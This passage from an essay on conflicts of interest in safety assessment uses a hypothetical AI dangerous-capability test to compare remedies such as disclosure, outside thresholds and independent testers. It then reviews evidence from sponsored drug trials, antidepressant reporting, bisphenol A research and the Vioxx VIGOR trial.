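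The in-house evaluator from the earlier example estimates a 5% chance that a model is dangerous and recommends release. If she discloses only that she owns shares in the firm, readers can guess that she leans towards release, but not by how much. She would also have recommended release at an estimate of 0.5%, where society would have agreed, or 9%, where it would have strongly disagreed. If she discloses her 5% estimate and her 10% threshold, anyone with a 1% threshold can reach the opposite recommendation without knowing about her finances.

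The same is true of the ten-run test. If the firm says only that its model passed, readers cannot tell how much the pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous. If it adds that it required three successes to flag a model, they can calculate that a model that passes still has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, and compare that with their own threshold. Publishing the number of successes is better still. The table keeps the earlier assumptions, including that one model in fifty is dangerous.

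| Successes in ten runs | Result under the three-success rule | Chance that the model is dangerous | Verdict of a reader with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 0.3% | Release |
| 1 | Pass | 3% | Hold back |
| 2 | Pass | 29% | Hold back |
| 3 | Flag | 83% | Hold back |

A model with two successes passes the firm's test, although its 29% chance of being dangerous is above even the firm's own threshold of 10%. Publishing the number of successes would expose the mistake.

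Readers also need to know the assumptions behind a verdict in order to recompute it. If the firm assumed that only one model in 500 was dangerous, it would put the chance of danger after a single success at 0.3% instead of 3%, and the model would clear society's threshold. Elliott and Resnik (2019) point out in *Making Open Science Work for Science and Society* that efforts to promote some forms of transparency may do little for others. For example, a developer could publish thousands of test transcripts without saying what result would have stopped the launch.

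Openness about values need not make the evidence a matter of opinion. In *Transparency of Values in Science*, Elliott and Resnik agreed with a critic that the evidence stays the same whatever standard people apply to it. The form of evidence required varies with the decision, although people also disagree about how to interpret and weigh the evidence they have.

### Whether readers can use the information

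Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that disclosure often gives the public a reason to trust scientists less. Learning that an author has a conflict of interest normally lowers a reader's trust unless the reader can tell how the conflict affected the conclusions. The same applies when scientists disclose their value choices, many of which are too technical for most people to follow.

Schroeder's main example is the Global Burden of Disease Study, which in 1996 attributed almost 11% of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. This was one of the study's most prominent findings, but it depended heavily on the researchers' choices to give less weight to health losses further in the future and more to losses in the middle years of life. Without these adjustments, the psychiatric share fell from 10.5% to 5.6%. Schroeder has identified more than ten value choices that noticeably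 affected the study's results, and he thinks a non-expert could hardly work out how they interact.

Defenders of disclosure reply that scientists can explain their choices well enough for readers to "backtrack", or see how values influenced a result and what it might have been under other values. Schroeder doubts that this is generally feasible. His own example partly supports the defenders, since he found both percentages in the study's summary, published in 1996, which made a correction possible. But the study's main claim was not qualified, and Schroeder believed he was the first to draw attention to the discrepancy, more than two decades later.

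AI developers' reports have a smaller audience of regulators, rival firms and specialist researchers, many of whom can do the arithmetic. Schroeder's objection is weaker for these readers than for the general public, as long as the reports give the numbers. Some details may have to stay confidential, because a full description of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Experiments can test how people respond to disclosures, but even a perfectly informed reader may be unable to act. In the 5% example, the firm can release the model even though everyone can see that it used a threshold of 10%.

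### Using the public's error costs

Schroeder's own solution is a form of external deference. He argues that when research requires a value judgment, scientists should base their main results on democratic values, which are roughly those of the public or its representatives. Surveys, referendums or citizens' deliberations could identify these values, although someone would have to exclude racist and other illegitimate values and correct views that rest on false beliefs. Scientists could still publish a second, clearly labelled analysis based on their own values or their sponsor's.

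Under this proposal, the in-house evaluator still estimates a 5% chance of danger, but she compares it with society's threshold of 1% and recommends holding the model back. She might add in an appendix that the firm's own threshold would have favoured release. Readers would not have to study her methods to learn whose values she had used, and a competent evaluator with different politics should reach roughly the same main result. Schroeder also notes that sponsors could no longer choose an extreme standard of evidence to suit themselves.

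In practice, it is difficult to find out how bad the public considers each kind of error. Schroeder suggests that scientific societies do this for their fields, so that individual researchers don't have to. He also thinks rough knowledge is often enough. For example, tobacco companies clearly demanded far too much proof before accepting that smoking causes lung cancer, even if we don't know exactly how much proof the public wants about health hazards. In the 5% example, the exact threshold doesn't matter, because any figure below 5% leads to the same recommendation.

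Some people will disagree with the majority's values. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health and reads that a pesticide is safe by the public's standard. He thinks she should accept this as a basis for government policy, but may reasonably ignore it when deciding what to use in her own garden. Releasing a dangerous AI model is more like the policy decision, because people cannot avoid an attack by choosing not to use the model. This makes a shared threshold easier to defend. But Schroeder leaves open which population's values should count when research matters internationally, and AI developers cannot avoid that question because a model released in one country can harm people in many others.

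Assessors could instead defer to a scientific community's standards, which Wilholt regards as the basis of trust between researchers. But conventions that suit a research field may not suit a decision about public safety. Elliott and Resnik observe that some fields' conventions for inferring harm could leave the public at risk for long periods while scientists gather evidence. They note that tort law and chemical regulation sometimes accept weaker evidence for this reason. A developer that required a leading journal's standard of proof before calling its model dangerous would be deferring to an outside standard that is wrong for the decision.

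### What an outside threshold leaves to the firm

Even a well-chosen threshold does not determine which test produces the risk estimate. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the firm runs the ten-run test and reports only a pass or a flag. If the firm flags models after three successes, it would break the regulation, because a model that passes still has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Flagging models after two successes lowers that chance to about 0.8%, which complies.

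But under the two-success rule, a pass would cover both models with no successes, which have a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, and models with one success, which have a 3% chance. The firm would release both. Society's expected loss would be 0.76 units per model, nearly twice the 0.39 under the one-success rule. The firm's expected loss would fall from 0.20 units to 0.08, so the firm has good reason to prefer the two-success rule.

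The regulator can close this loophole by applying the threshold to the actual number of successes, but poor elicitation would still be a problem. Suppose the evaluators put so little effort into prompting that every model shows only a quarter of its true success rate. A model with no successes would appear to have a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, when the correct figure would be about 1.3%. The firm could honestly report all ten runs and still release a model that the regulation was meant to stop.

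Defenders of external deference can reply that outsiders should also set standards for the tests. In this example, that is more valuable than setting the pass mark, because society is far better off with fifty runs and the firm's pass mark than with ten runs and society's own. A regulator that can enforce only one requirement should therefore choose the number of runs. It is harder to specify in advance how much effort testers should put into prompting, and a fixed list of tests will go out of date as models gain new abilities.

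Definitions leave further room for choice. *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* describes how regulators and health bodies disagreed about what counts as an endocrine disruptor. In the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's definition covered substances that interfere with the body's natural hormones, while the European Union and the World Health Organization required them to cause adverse health effects. Two regulators with the same evidence threshold could therefore classify the same chemical differently. Similarly, a 1% threshold for models that give attackers "meaningful" help leaves much of the original problem if the developer decides what is meaningful.

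### Separating measurement, judgment and the release decision

Separation of roles gives some of this work to other people. In the simplest version, an outside laboratory tests the model and reports, say, a 5% chance that it is dangerous, and the firm decides whether to release it. This protects the estimate from weak prompting, provided the laboratory has enough access to the model. It does not change the firm's threshold, so a firm that accepts a 5% risk will still release the model.

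Another version separates judging a model's danger from deciding whether to release it, as environmental regulators have long tried to do with their own decisions. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the US National Research Council advised agencies to keep risk assessment clearly distinct from risk management. Assessors would estimate the harm a chemical might do, and managers would decide how to respond, considering costs, law and politics. The council accepted that assessors often must fill gaps in the data with assumptions, for example when they infer the effects of low doses in people from the effects of high doses in animals. It wanted agencies to adopt guidelines for making such assumptions consistently.

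Douglas objects that this division does not make risk assessment value-free, because assessors have to judge whether evidence is sufficient before managers see their results. The pathologists who examined the dioxin slides, for example, had to classify the borderline growths before any official could weigh the costs of regulation. The council later moved closer to her position. According to Elliott and Resnik, its 1996 report *Understanding Risk* found that keeping the characterisation of risk purely value-free was usually unrealistic, and recommended broad deliberation about the values involved.

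Separating a model's assessors from the people responsible for its launch does not make assessment value-free, but it can stop those people from altering the findings. If an AI developer's assessors formally report a 5% chance of danger and its executives release the model, the executives cannot later claim that the tests gave no cause for concern. But they can still release it, so an independent verdict protects the public only if the firm must obey it, or at least justify overruling it to someone with the power to object.

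### Separating the assessor from the payer

An assessor who doesn't work for the developer can still depend on the developer's money. The philosopher James Robert Brown has proposed ending that dependence in medical research. *Funding, objectivity and the socialization of medical research* (2002) recommended abolishing patents and funding the research publicly through national health care systems. *Patents and Progress* (2016) added that public agencies should do all the testing and analysis and that the public should own the results. Brown introduced this as an implausible conclusion that he would try to justify.

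Brown's *Politics, Method, and Medical Research* argues that intellectual property rights are corrupting medical science, and is concerned more with the quality of research than with its morality. Scientists often change their methods when they discover a source of error, and Brown thought the change needed here was political. Socialising research outright, in Brown's view, would serve science better than new regulations to control the problem. A public agency that tested AI models would likewise lose no revenue from a delayed release, so the firm's losses from a false alarm would not raise the agency's threshold for calling a model dangerous.

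Public ownership might remove benefits of links between industry and universities that philosophers have tended to overlook. Holman's literature review, summarised in *Public research and private knowledge* (Leefmann, Böttcher and colleagues, 2023), found that researchers in science policy mostly regard these links as beneficial, whereas philosophers of science mostly regard them as corrosive. Independent testing does not require public ownership, however. *In favour of a Millian proposal to reform biomedical research* (Reiss, 2010) criticised Brown's approach and proposed combining independent clinical research with changes to intellectual property, better alignment between the interests of innovators and patients, and additional regulation. For AI, a government or an industry-wide fund could pay for testing while private firms continued to build the models.

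### The interests of independent assessors

An evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have other conflicts of interest. In the same collection, Sikimić uses the development of COVID-19 vaccines to argue that publicly funded research can threaten the integrity of science in similar ways to privately funded research, and that many funding arrangements mix public and private money. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may dislike delay as much as a company does.

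Outside evaluators who sell their services to developers may lose the next contract if they raise a false alarm, while a danger they miss may not come to light for years. Developers can also choose lenient evaluators, as Holman and Bruner's model suggests, without asking anyone to change a result.

Other outside evaluators have an incentive to find danger. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI may gain attention from an alarming result and little from a reassuring one. Suppose it holds back any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. For a model with a 0.5% chance, the expected loss to society would be 0.995 units if the model were held back and 0.495 if it were released.

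These examples show that replacing the assessor may replace one private threshold with another. An outside assessor may need a threshold set by someone else as much as the firm's own staff do. The examples do not show that independent assessors are as biased as in-house evaluators. An assessor with no stake in a particular launch lacks one strong reason to favour it, and assessors with different interests will not all err in the same direction.

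### Biddle's adversarial hearings

Justin Biddle, also a philosopher of science, thinks reformers should stop looking for disinterested assessors. According to Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Editor's Pick*, his 2013 proposal for drug research is to stop pretending that science can be free of interests and to build disagreement into the approval process. He blames scientists' working environment more than individual greed, arguing that commercial interests have become so dominant that some kinds of criticism are missing or go unheard.

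Biddle based his proposal on the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz advocated in the 1960s and 1970s. As Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* describes it, rival experts would defend their claims in public and cross-examine each other before a panel of impartial scientists. The panel would then advise Congress and the president, giving a verdict on the disputed scientific points and identifying where the two sides agreed. Nobody put the plan into practice.

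Curry (2014), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, quotes Biddle's adaptation. Under it, a regulator such as the FDA would hold hearings on controversial drugs, including some already on sale. Two groups of advocates would argue opposing positions, and a panel of judges would reach a provisional conclusion that it could revise as evidence accumulated. The regulator would treat the company and the scientists it sponsors as advocates for a hypothesis. Curry notes that this makes arguments about advocacy and funding sources largely irrelevant, since everyone knows which side each speaker is on.

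At a hearing about the AI model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the opposing side could question much more than that figure. It could ask how hard the evaluators prompted the model, why they stopped after ten runs, and what they would have counted as a success. It would have a reason to look for choices that disclosure might omit and an outside threshold might not cover.

The hearing would work only if the opposing side had enough money, expertise and access to find those weaknesses. A developer can afford many specialists, whereas the people who would be harmed by a missed danger are scattered and may not know they are at risk. The judges would also need an evidence threshold. With a 10% threshold, they could hear excellent arguments from both sides and still allow the release. If each side exaggerates, the judges may find it harder to reach an accurate estimate than a single careful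 assessor would. Hearings are therefore best suited to the cases Biddle intended them for, where the existing evidence does not settle the question.

### Combining the remedies

The 5% example shows where each remedy falls short when used alone.

| Remedy | What happens to the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The firm discloses its interests | The firm releases it | Readers cannot tell how much the interests mattered |
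| The firm discloses its estimate and threshold | The firm releases it | Readers disagree but may be unable to act |
| The firm's staff apply society's 1% threshold | They recommend holding it back | A weaker test could have produced an estimate below 1% |
| Outsiders run the tests | The firm releases it | The firm still applies its 10% threshold |
| Outsiders judge the results | The outcome depends on their threshold | They have interests of their own, and the firm may overrule them |

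Combining these measures makes some of the gaps easier to close. A regulator cannot check whether a firm has applied a 1% threshold unless it sees the estimate and the test behind it, so external deference depends on disclosure, at least to the regulator. An outside threshold limits how far an independent assessor's own caution or her client's impatience can affect her judgment. If she also runs the tests, the firm cannot get around the threshold by prompting the model weakly.

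Combining remedies takes time and money, and it can delay the release of a harmless model. The full set may not be worthwhile for a model that is clearly weaker than one already in use, and publishing the comparison could be enough. Reliably holding back the model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would take a threshold set outside the firm, a test that the firm cannot weaken and a verdict that its executives cannot overrule. The public would also need disclosure to tell whether these safeguards were working, though disclosure would not change the verdict.

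## Statistical comparisons of sponsored and independent research

These safeguards are worthwhile only if an assessor's interests change the findings. A single study seldom settles this, because a result that suits the sponsor may also be correct. Researchers have therefore compared many results by who paid for them. Much of this work is on medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most medical trial reports declare their funding, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

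### Drug and device studies

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The main results are risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

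| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Harm results favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If half of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The last row suggests that part of the bias arises after the data have been collected, when researchers write their conclusions.

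The result for harms is much less certain. Cochrane describes the two groups as similar, but the confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results in sponsored studies to nearly three times as many. Four papers are too few to distinguish a large bias from none. This uncertainty matters for AI because tests for dangerous capabilities are more like studies of a drug's harms than studies of its benefits.

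Sponsored studies did no worse than independent ones on most standard measures of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and how many patients dropped out. They were 1.25 times as likely to have adequate blinding (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.50). Cochrane concluded that the standard measures cannot explain the bias. A trial can do well on all of them and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

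The review also concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison of this kind cannot establish causation by itself, because companies choose what to fund. A firm that drops unpromising drugs early will get good results from its later trials even if everyone involved is honest.

One way to rule out a firm's skill at picking good drugs as the explanation is to compare studies of the same drug for the same disease. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* examined meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. Of those with industry support, 40% recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. That difference could have been due to chance, but the same researchers had previously found a statistically significant difference after closely matching the drugs and diseases.

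Sponsored and independent studies may also make different comparisons. Suppose a company tests its drug against a placebo and a university tests it against the best existing treatment. The company will probably get the more favourable result, and both results may be right. The company is still responsible for choosing the easier comparison, and its trial will tell readers little about how the drug compares with the best existing treatment.

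The bias does not appear in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found an association with positive results and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. The figures for drugs and devices are therefore a poor guide to the size of any bias in other fields, including AI.

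### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Another approach is to compare each trial with its own published report, which removes any difference in the quality of the products or the questions asked. This requires a complete list of trials, and the FDA has one for the drugs it approves. Companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the agency, which receives the plans before the trials begin. Its files therefore include trials that went badly and record what each trial was originally meant to measure. Someone reading only the journals cannot know that a trial is missing or that its authors have changed the main outcome. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that the FDA's review leaves companies less room to manipulate their analyses.

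*Reporting bias in medical research* summarises a 2008 study in which Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to check 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 remained unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published ones conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was also about a third larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's files (0.31).

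*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments: the case of depression* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Five more had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. That left only ten of the 77 published trials reported as negative without either distortion.

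Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved somewhat. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs, with 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials had accurate published reports, as did seven of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The average effect was 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) in the FDA's files and 0.29 (0.23 to 0.36) in the journals, an exaggeration half as large as for the older drugs. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

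The remaining problems could be subtle. For example, two trials of desvenlafaxine had each failed to show a significant benefit. A single article pooled their data and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which made the combined result significant. It did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of its results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the original method, the effect was 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.28), which is compatible with no benefit.

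Between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, medical journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results publicly. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

Neither of Turner's studies compared company trials with independent ones, so they cannot be used to judge whether companies hide failures more often than academics do. Journals may prefer positive results whoever submits them, and selective reporting also occurs in fields with little industry money. The studies also measured how well the drugs worked, and a company might be more or less open about harms. But the finding that the drugs' benefits were exaggerated is hard to dispute, because it comes from comparing two accounts of the same trials.

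### Counting studies of bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used to make polycarbonate plastic and the resins that line food cans. British scientists discovered in the 1930s that it mimics oestrogen, a female sex hormone. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that people could safely consume 50 micrograms a day per kilogram of body weight. It calculated this figure by dividing the lowest dose in the available animal experiments, 50 milligrams, by 1,000.

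Vom Saal and Welshons (2006) write in *Large effects from small exposures* that nobody had checked the estimate in an experiment until their laboratory did. In 1997, the laboratory reported that feeding pregnant mice 2 or 20 micrograms per kilogram a day enlarged the prostates of their male offspring. Many other studies followed.

*An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), by the biologist Frederick vom Saal and his colleague Claude Hughes, covered 115 animal studies, of which 94 reported significant effects. According to the breakdown by funder quoted on the blog Effect Measure (2005), effects appeared in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies (90%) and in none of the 11 industry-funded studies. If we treat the studies as independent of one another, the 95% intervals are 83% to 95% for government and 0% to 28% for industry, so chance cannot plausibly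 explain the gap.

Vom Saal and Hughes were responding to a report in which the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis had called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak". In a later letter, *Bisphenol A* (2006), they objected that the American Plastics Council had paid for the report and that it covered only 19 studies.

Vom Saal and Welshons's count also has weaknesses. "Low dose" meant anything below 50 milligrams, which is 1,000 times the official safe dose, and only 31 publications reported effects below the safe dose itself. A study could also count as positive without showing a consistent pattern across doses. One study on the list found a change in the weight of rats' prostates at 10, 1,000 and 10,000 micrograms, but not at 1 or 100. Gies and Soto argue in *Bisphenol A* that hormones often have stronger effects at medium doses than at high ones, so an irregular pattern may be real,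 but it may also be noise. A study that makes 20 independent measurements at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one effect even if none exists.

But the industry studies also measured many outcomes, so they should have had a few positive results by chance, unless the researchers dismissed such results as noise. If they did, the two groups differed in how they interpreted data as well as in what they found.

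### The choice of rat

Much of the argument has been about a large industry-sponsored study that the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl and her colleagues published in 2002. They fed BPA to three generations of a common laboratory rat, the CD Sprague-Dawley, with 30 animals of each sex per dose in every generation. They found no effects at low doses. Vom Saal and Welshons objected that this rat hardly responds even to powerful oestrogenic drugs, and that the study had no positive control, which would have been a group given a known oestrogen. A panel of the US National Toxicology Program had advised choosing animals for their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity". Wilholt regards this case as a breach of research convention.

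The choice of animal also determined which error the study risked. A study of insensitive rats will miss a real danger if people respond to BPA as sensitive mice do, and a study of the mice will raise a false alarm if people respond as the rats do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people resemble the mice, and that regulators will ban the chemical if the study finds an effect. Suppose also that society loses 1 unit from an unnecessary ban and 10 from failing to ban a harmful chemical. The expected loss to society is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units with mice and 0.2 × 10 = 2 with rats. A manufacturer that bears the full loss from a ban but only 2 units of the harm would do better with rats, because it would expect to lose 0.4 units with them and 0.8 with mice.

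Researchers can also choose an animal that makes false alarms more likely. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* (Racovita and Spök, 2022) describes a 2012 French study that reported tumours in Sprague-Dawley rats fed genetically modified maize. Some of the researchers belonged to an organisation critical of such crops. Between 5% and 90% of Sprague-Dawley rats develop mammary tumours spontaneously, depending on their diet and origin, and the study had only ten rats per group. The publisher withdrew the article, but the researchers later republished their findings elsewhere.

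### The defence of the industry studies

Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, defended the rat study and a later one on mice. She had followed a government testing guideline, which did not require a positive control because regulators had already validated the design. The same kind of rat had responded to natural oestrogen in another of her studies. When European regulators asked for evidence from mice, her laboratory ran a study with a positive control and again found no effects at low doses. A rat study funded by the Japanese government also found none.

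Tyl also criticized the academic research. Vom Saal's prostate result came from groups of six or seven males, and two other teams had failed to reproduce it. Some studies had injected or implanted BPA, but people mostly swallow it, and the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of a swallowed dose before it reaches the bloodstream.

Critics thought the positive control undermined the mouse study. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, the mice needed at least 100 micrograms of natural oestrogen per kilogram before they showed an effect. BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker at activating the main oestrogen receptors, so the study could not have detected its effects at the doses people encounter. Tyl replied that oestrogen given in food needs a higher dose to work, and that she had seen one effect at a tenth of the concentration. But even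 if the mice responded to 10 micrograms of oestrogen, the same reasoning implies that they would respond to BPA only at about 10 milligrams, or 200 times the official safe dose. The study is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests.

This does not establish that low doses are harmful. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* rejects the criticism that the industry studies used insensitive animals, and suggests that those studies found no effects because there were none. It adds that vom Saal's laboratory has closed its colony of the original mice, so nobody can determine whether those mice were unusually sensitive or the result was a mistake. Vom Saal and Welshons say that an independent study had already confirmed the finding in a different strain.

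### Disagreement among public bodies

The US government tried to settle the matter with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA. Food Packaging Forum describes it as an attempt to combine academic and government methods, led by the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. The choice of animal caused trouble again. EHN's *Exposed*, a journalistic investigation, reported that the FDA had insisted on a rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. It also found evidence of BPA contamination in the FDA's preliminary study. Similar contamination in the main study would have made the treated and untreated animals look more alike. The preliminary study had, however, included a synthetic oestrogen to check that the rats responded.

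The FDA does not sell plastic, so a laboratory may choose a rat like this without a financial interest in the result. The agency again declared BPA safe in 2018. In *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies over the 20,000-Fold Lowering*, vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues (2024) disagree and want regulators to use the programme's academic studies.

The European Food Safety Authority reached a very different conclusion from the FDA's. In 2023, it cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Average exposure exceeded the new limit in all age groups. The authority had previously relied on studies that followed official guidelines, but this time it also reviewed academic research. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment opposed the change because it considered the authority's methods contrary to established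 practice, and the European Medicines Agency also disputed them. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) called for criteria for the studies that risk assessments rely on. The European Commission sided with the food authority and announced plans to ban BPA in food packaging.

All these agencies are public bodies with no sales to lose, so profit cannot fully explain their disagreement. Much of it depends on whether an agency gives weight to academic experiments or mainly to guideline studies. Industry pays for many guideline studies and governments fund most of the academic work, so the gap in vom Saal and Hughes's count partly reflects the difference between these two kinds of research. A sponsor can still benefit from that difference simply by funding a method that some scientists already prefer, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

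### Applying these methods to AI tests

Researchers could compare AI developers' safety findings with those of outsiders if they matched the tests closely. A developer can examine a model without its safeguards, while an outsider may have only the public version, so the developer might find more danger because it has better access, not because it is more honest. It might also find less danger because it put less effort into elicitation, or bringing out the model's abilities. A fair comparison would use the same version of the model, the same tasks, the same number of attempts and similar effort on elicitation.

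Turner's method would require something like the FDA's files, in which developers record every test and its pass mark before the test begins. Without such a register, a developer could repeat a test and publish only the most reassuring result, and nothing in the report would look wrong because that result would be genuine. In the ten-run test described earlier, a dangerous model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 11% chance of recording no successes. That chance rises to 29% if the developer runs the whole test three times and reports only the best result, and to 43% if it runs the test five times.

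Developers sometimes have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a software fault that stopped the model from using its tools. A register would therefore need to include discarded results and why the developer discarded each one, so that outsiders could check whether the developer looked for faults as carefully after reassuring results as after alarming ones.

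## Case histories from drug and chemical safety

Even with a complete register of tests, outsiders would need internal records to learn why a company stopped counting early or left a result out of its report, and companies seldom volunteer those records. In drug and chemical safety, lawsuits, inspections and retractions have exposed some of them. These cases show how company assessors made particular choices and what regulators changed afterwards. They don't show how common such conduct is, because products that turn out well rarely lead to lawsuits.

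### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause dangerous stomach bleeding, and Merck wanted to claim that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. The FDA official Janet Woodcock told the US broadcaster PBS that the agency would not accept this claim without long trials against the older drugs. Merck therefore ran the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) reports that Vioxx roughly halved the rate of stomach complications. But the patients who took it had about five times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen.

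The trial's safety board, a panel that could see results during the trial and recommend stopping it, noticed the problem early. By 1 November 1999, according to NPR's *Timeline* (2007), 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. In its minutes, the board called the trends "disconcerting" but noted that the numbers were small. If the drugs had been equally risky, a split at least this uneven would have occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, so chance was a poor explanation. But the board could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does, and it let the trial continue.

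In December the board asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems. Merck wanted to wait and pool the results with those of other trials, but the board's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, pressed for an immediate analysis. In February 2000 they agreed to count only heart problems reported by 10 February, while the count of stomach problems continued for another month. Three more patients on Vioxx, and none on naproxen, had heart attacks that missed the earlier cut-off. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, later printed both sets of figures in an editorial, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

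| Heart attacks counted | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, to the cut-off | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the three later cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, to the cut-off | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| The same patients, with the three later cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

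Merck told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that it had left out the three heart attacks because they happened after a "pre-specified cutoff date". Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, told Pharm Exec that the safety board had chosen the date. If a drug's risk is constant, an early cut-off does not necessarily favour it, but removing time from both groups, in this case about 14% of the total, makes the estimate less certain. If the risk grows the longer patients take the drug, an early cut-off makes the drug look safer. Berman points out that heart attacks on Vioxx rose more steeply after eight months.

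Only some of the other design features favoured Merck. VIGOR used twice the dose approved for osteoarthritis, which should have made side effects easier to detect. But it excluded the patients at highest risk of heart disease, which made heart attacks rarer.

### Contestable judgments and withheld data

The published article suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them, whereas aspirin prevents roughly a third in people at high risk. But the 80% estimate was uncertain because there were only 24 heart attacks, and the lower end of its confidence interval was about 40%. The theory was therefore possible, though the article cited no evidence for it. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported it.

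Targum also concluded that naproxen would be the preferred drug as far as the heart was concerned. This was true whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective, so a patient choosing between the two did not need to know which. The question mattered only to someone comparing Vioxx with a different painkiller or with no drug, and for that person it was still open. The paper treated the more reassuring answer as the likely one, which in effect set a high evidence threshold for harm.

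People could reasonably disagree about this threshold, the cut-off date and whether to continue the trial, but leaving out known heart attacks is harder to defend. Curfman and his fellow editors cited an internal memorandum of 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors revised the manuscript twice afterwards without adding them. The editors also found, from a computer disk, that someone had deleted other data on heart problems two days before the authors first submitted the article. Merck told the FDA about the three heart attacks in October, but the article published on 23 November did not mention them.

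Including the three omitted heart attacks raised the overall relative risk only from 4.25 to 5. It did more to weaken the article's suggestion that the danger was confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin. With those cases included, the other patients also had three times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, although the confidence interval still just included no difference. The article's wording probably hid more than the omission did. It gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, reporting a relative risk of 0.2 on naproxen. This was accurate, but few readers would have noticed that it meant a fivefold risk on Vioxx.

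Merck's lawyer, Ted Mayer, defended the company in a response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a critical *BMJ* article by Harlan Krumholz and three colleagues. Mayer wrote that Merck had presented the later heart attacks at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, and that the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had known about them since that August. He also pointed out that Krumholz and his three co-authors had all consulted for lawyers suing Merck, and that Krumholz and his assistants would receive about $300,000. Curfman and colleagues at the *New England Journal* acknowledged learning of the cases in 2001, but said they had believed until late 2005 that the trial report's authors found out too late to include them.

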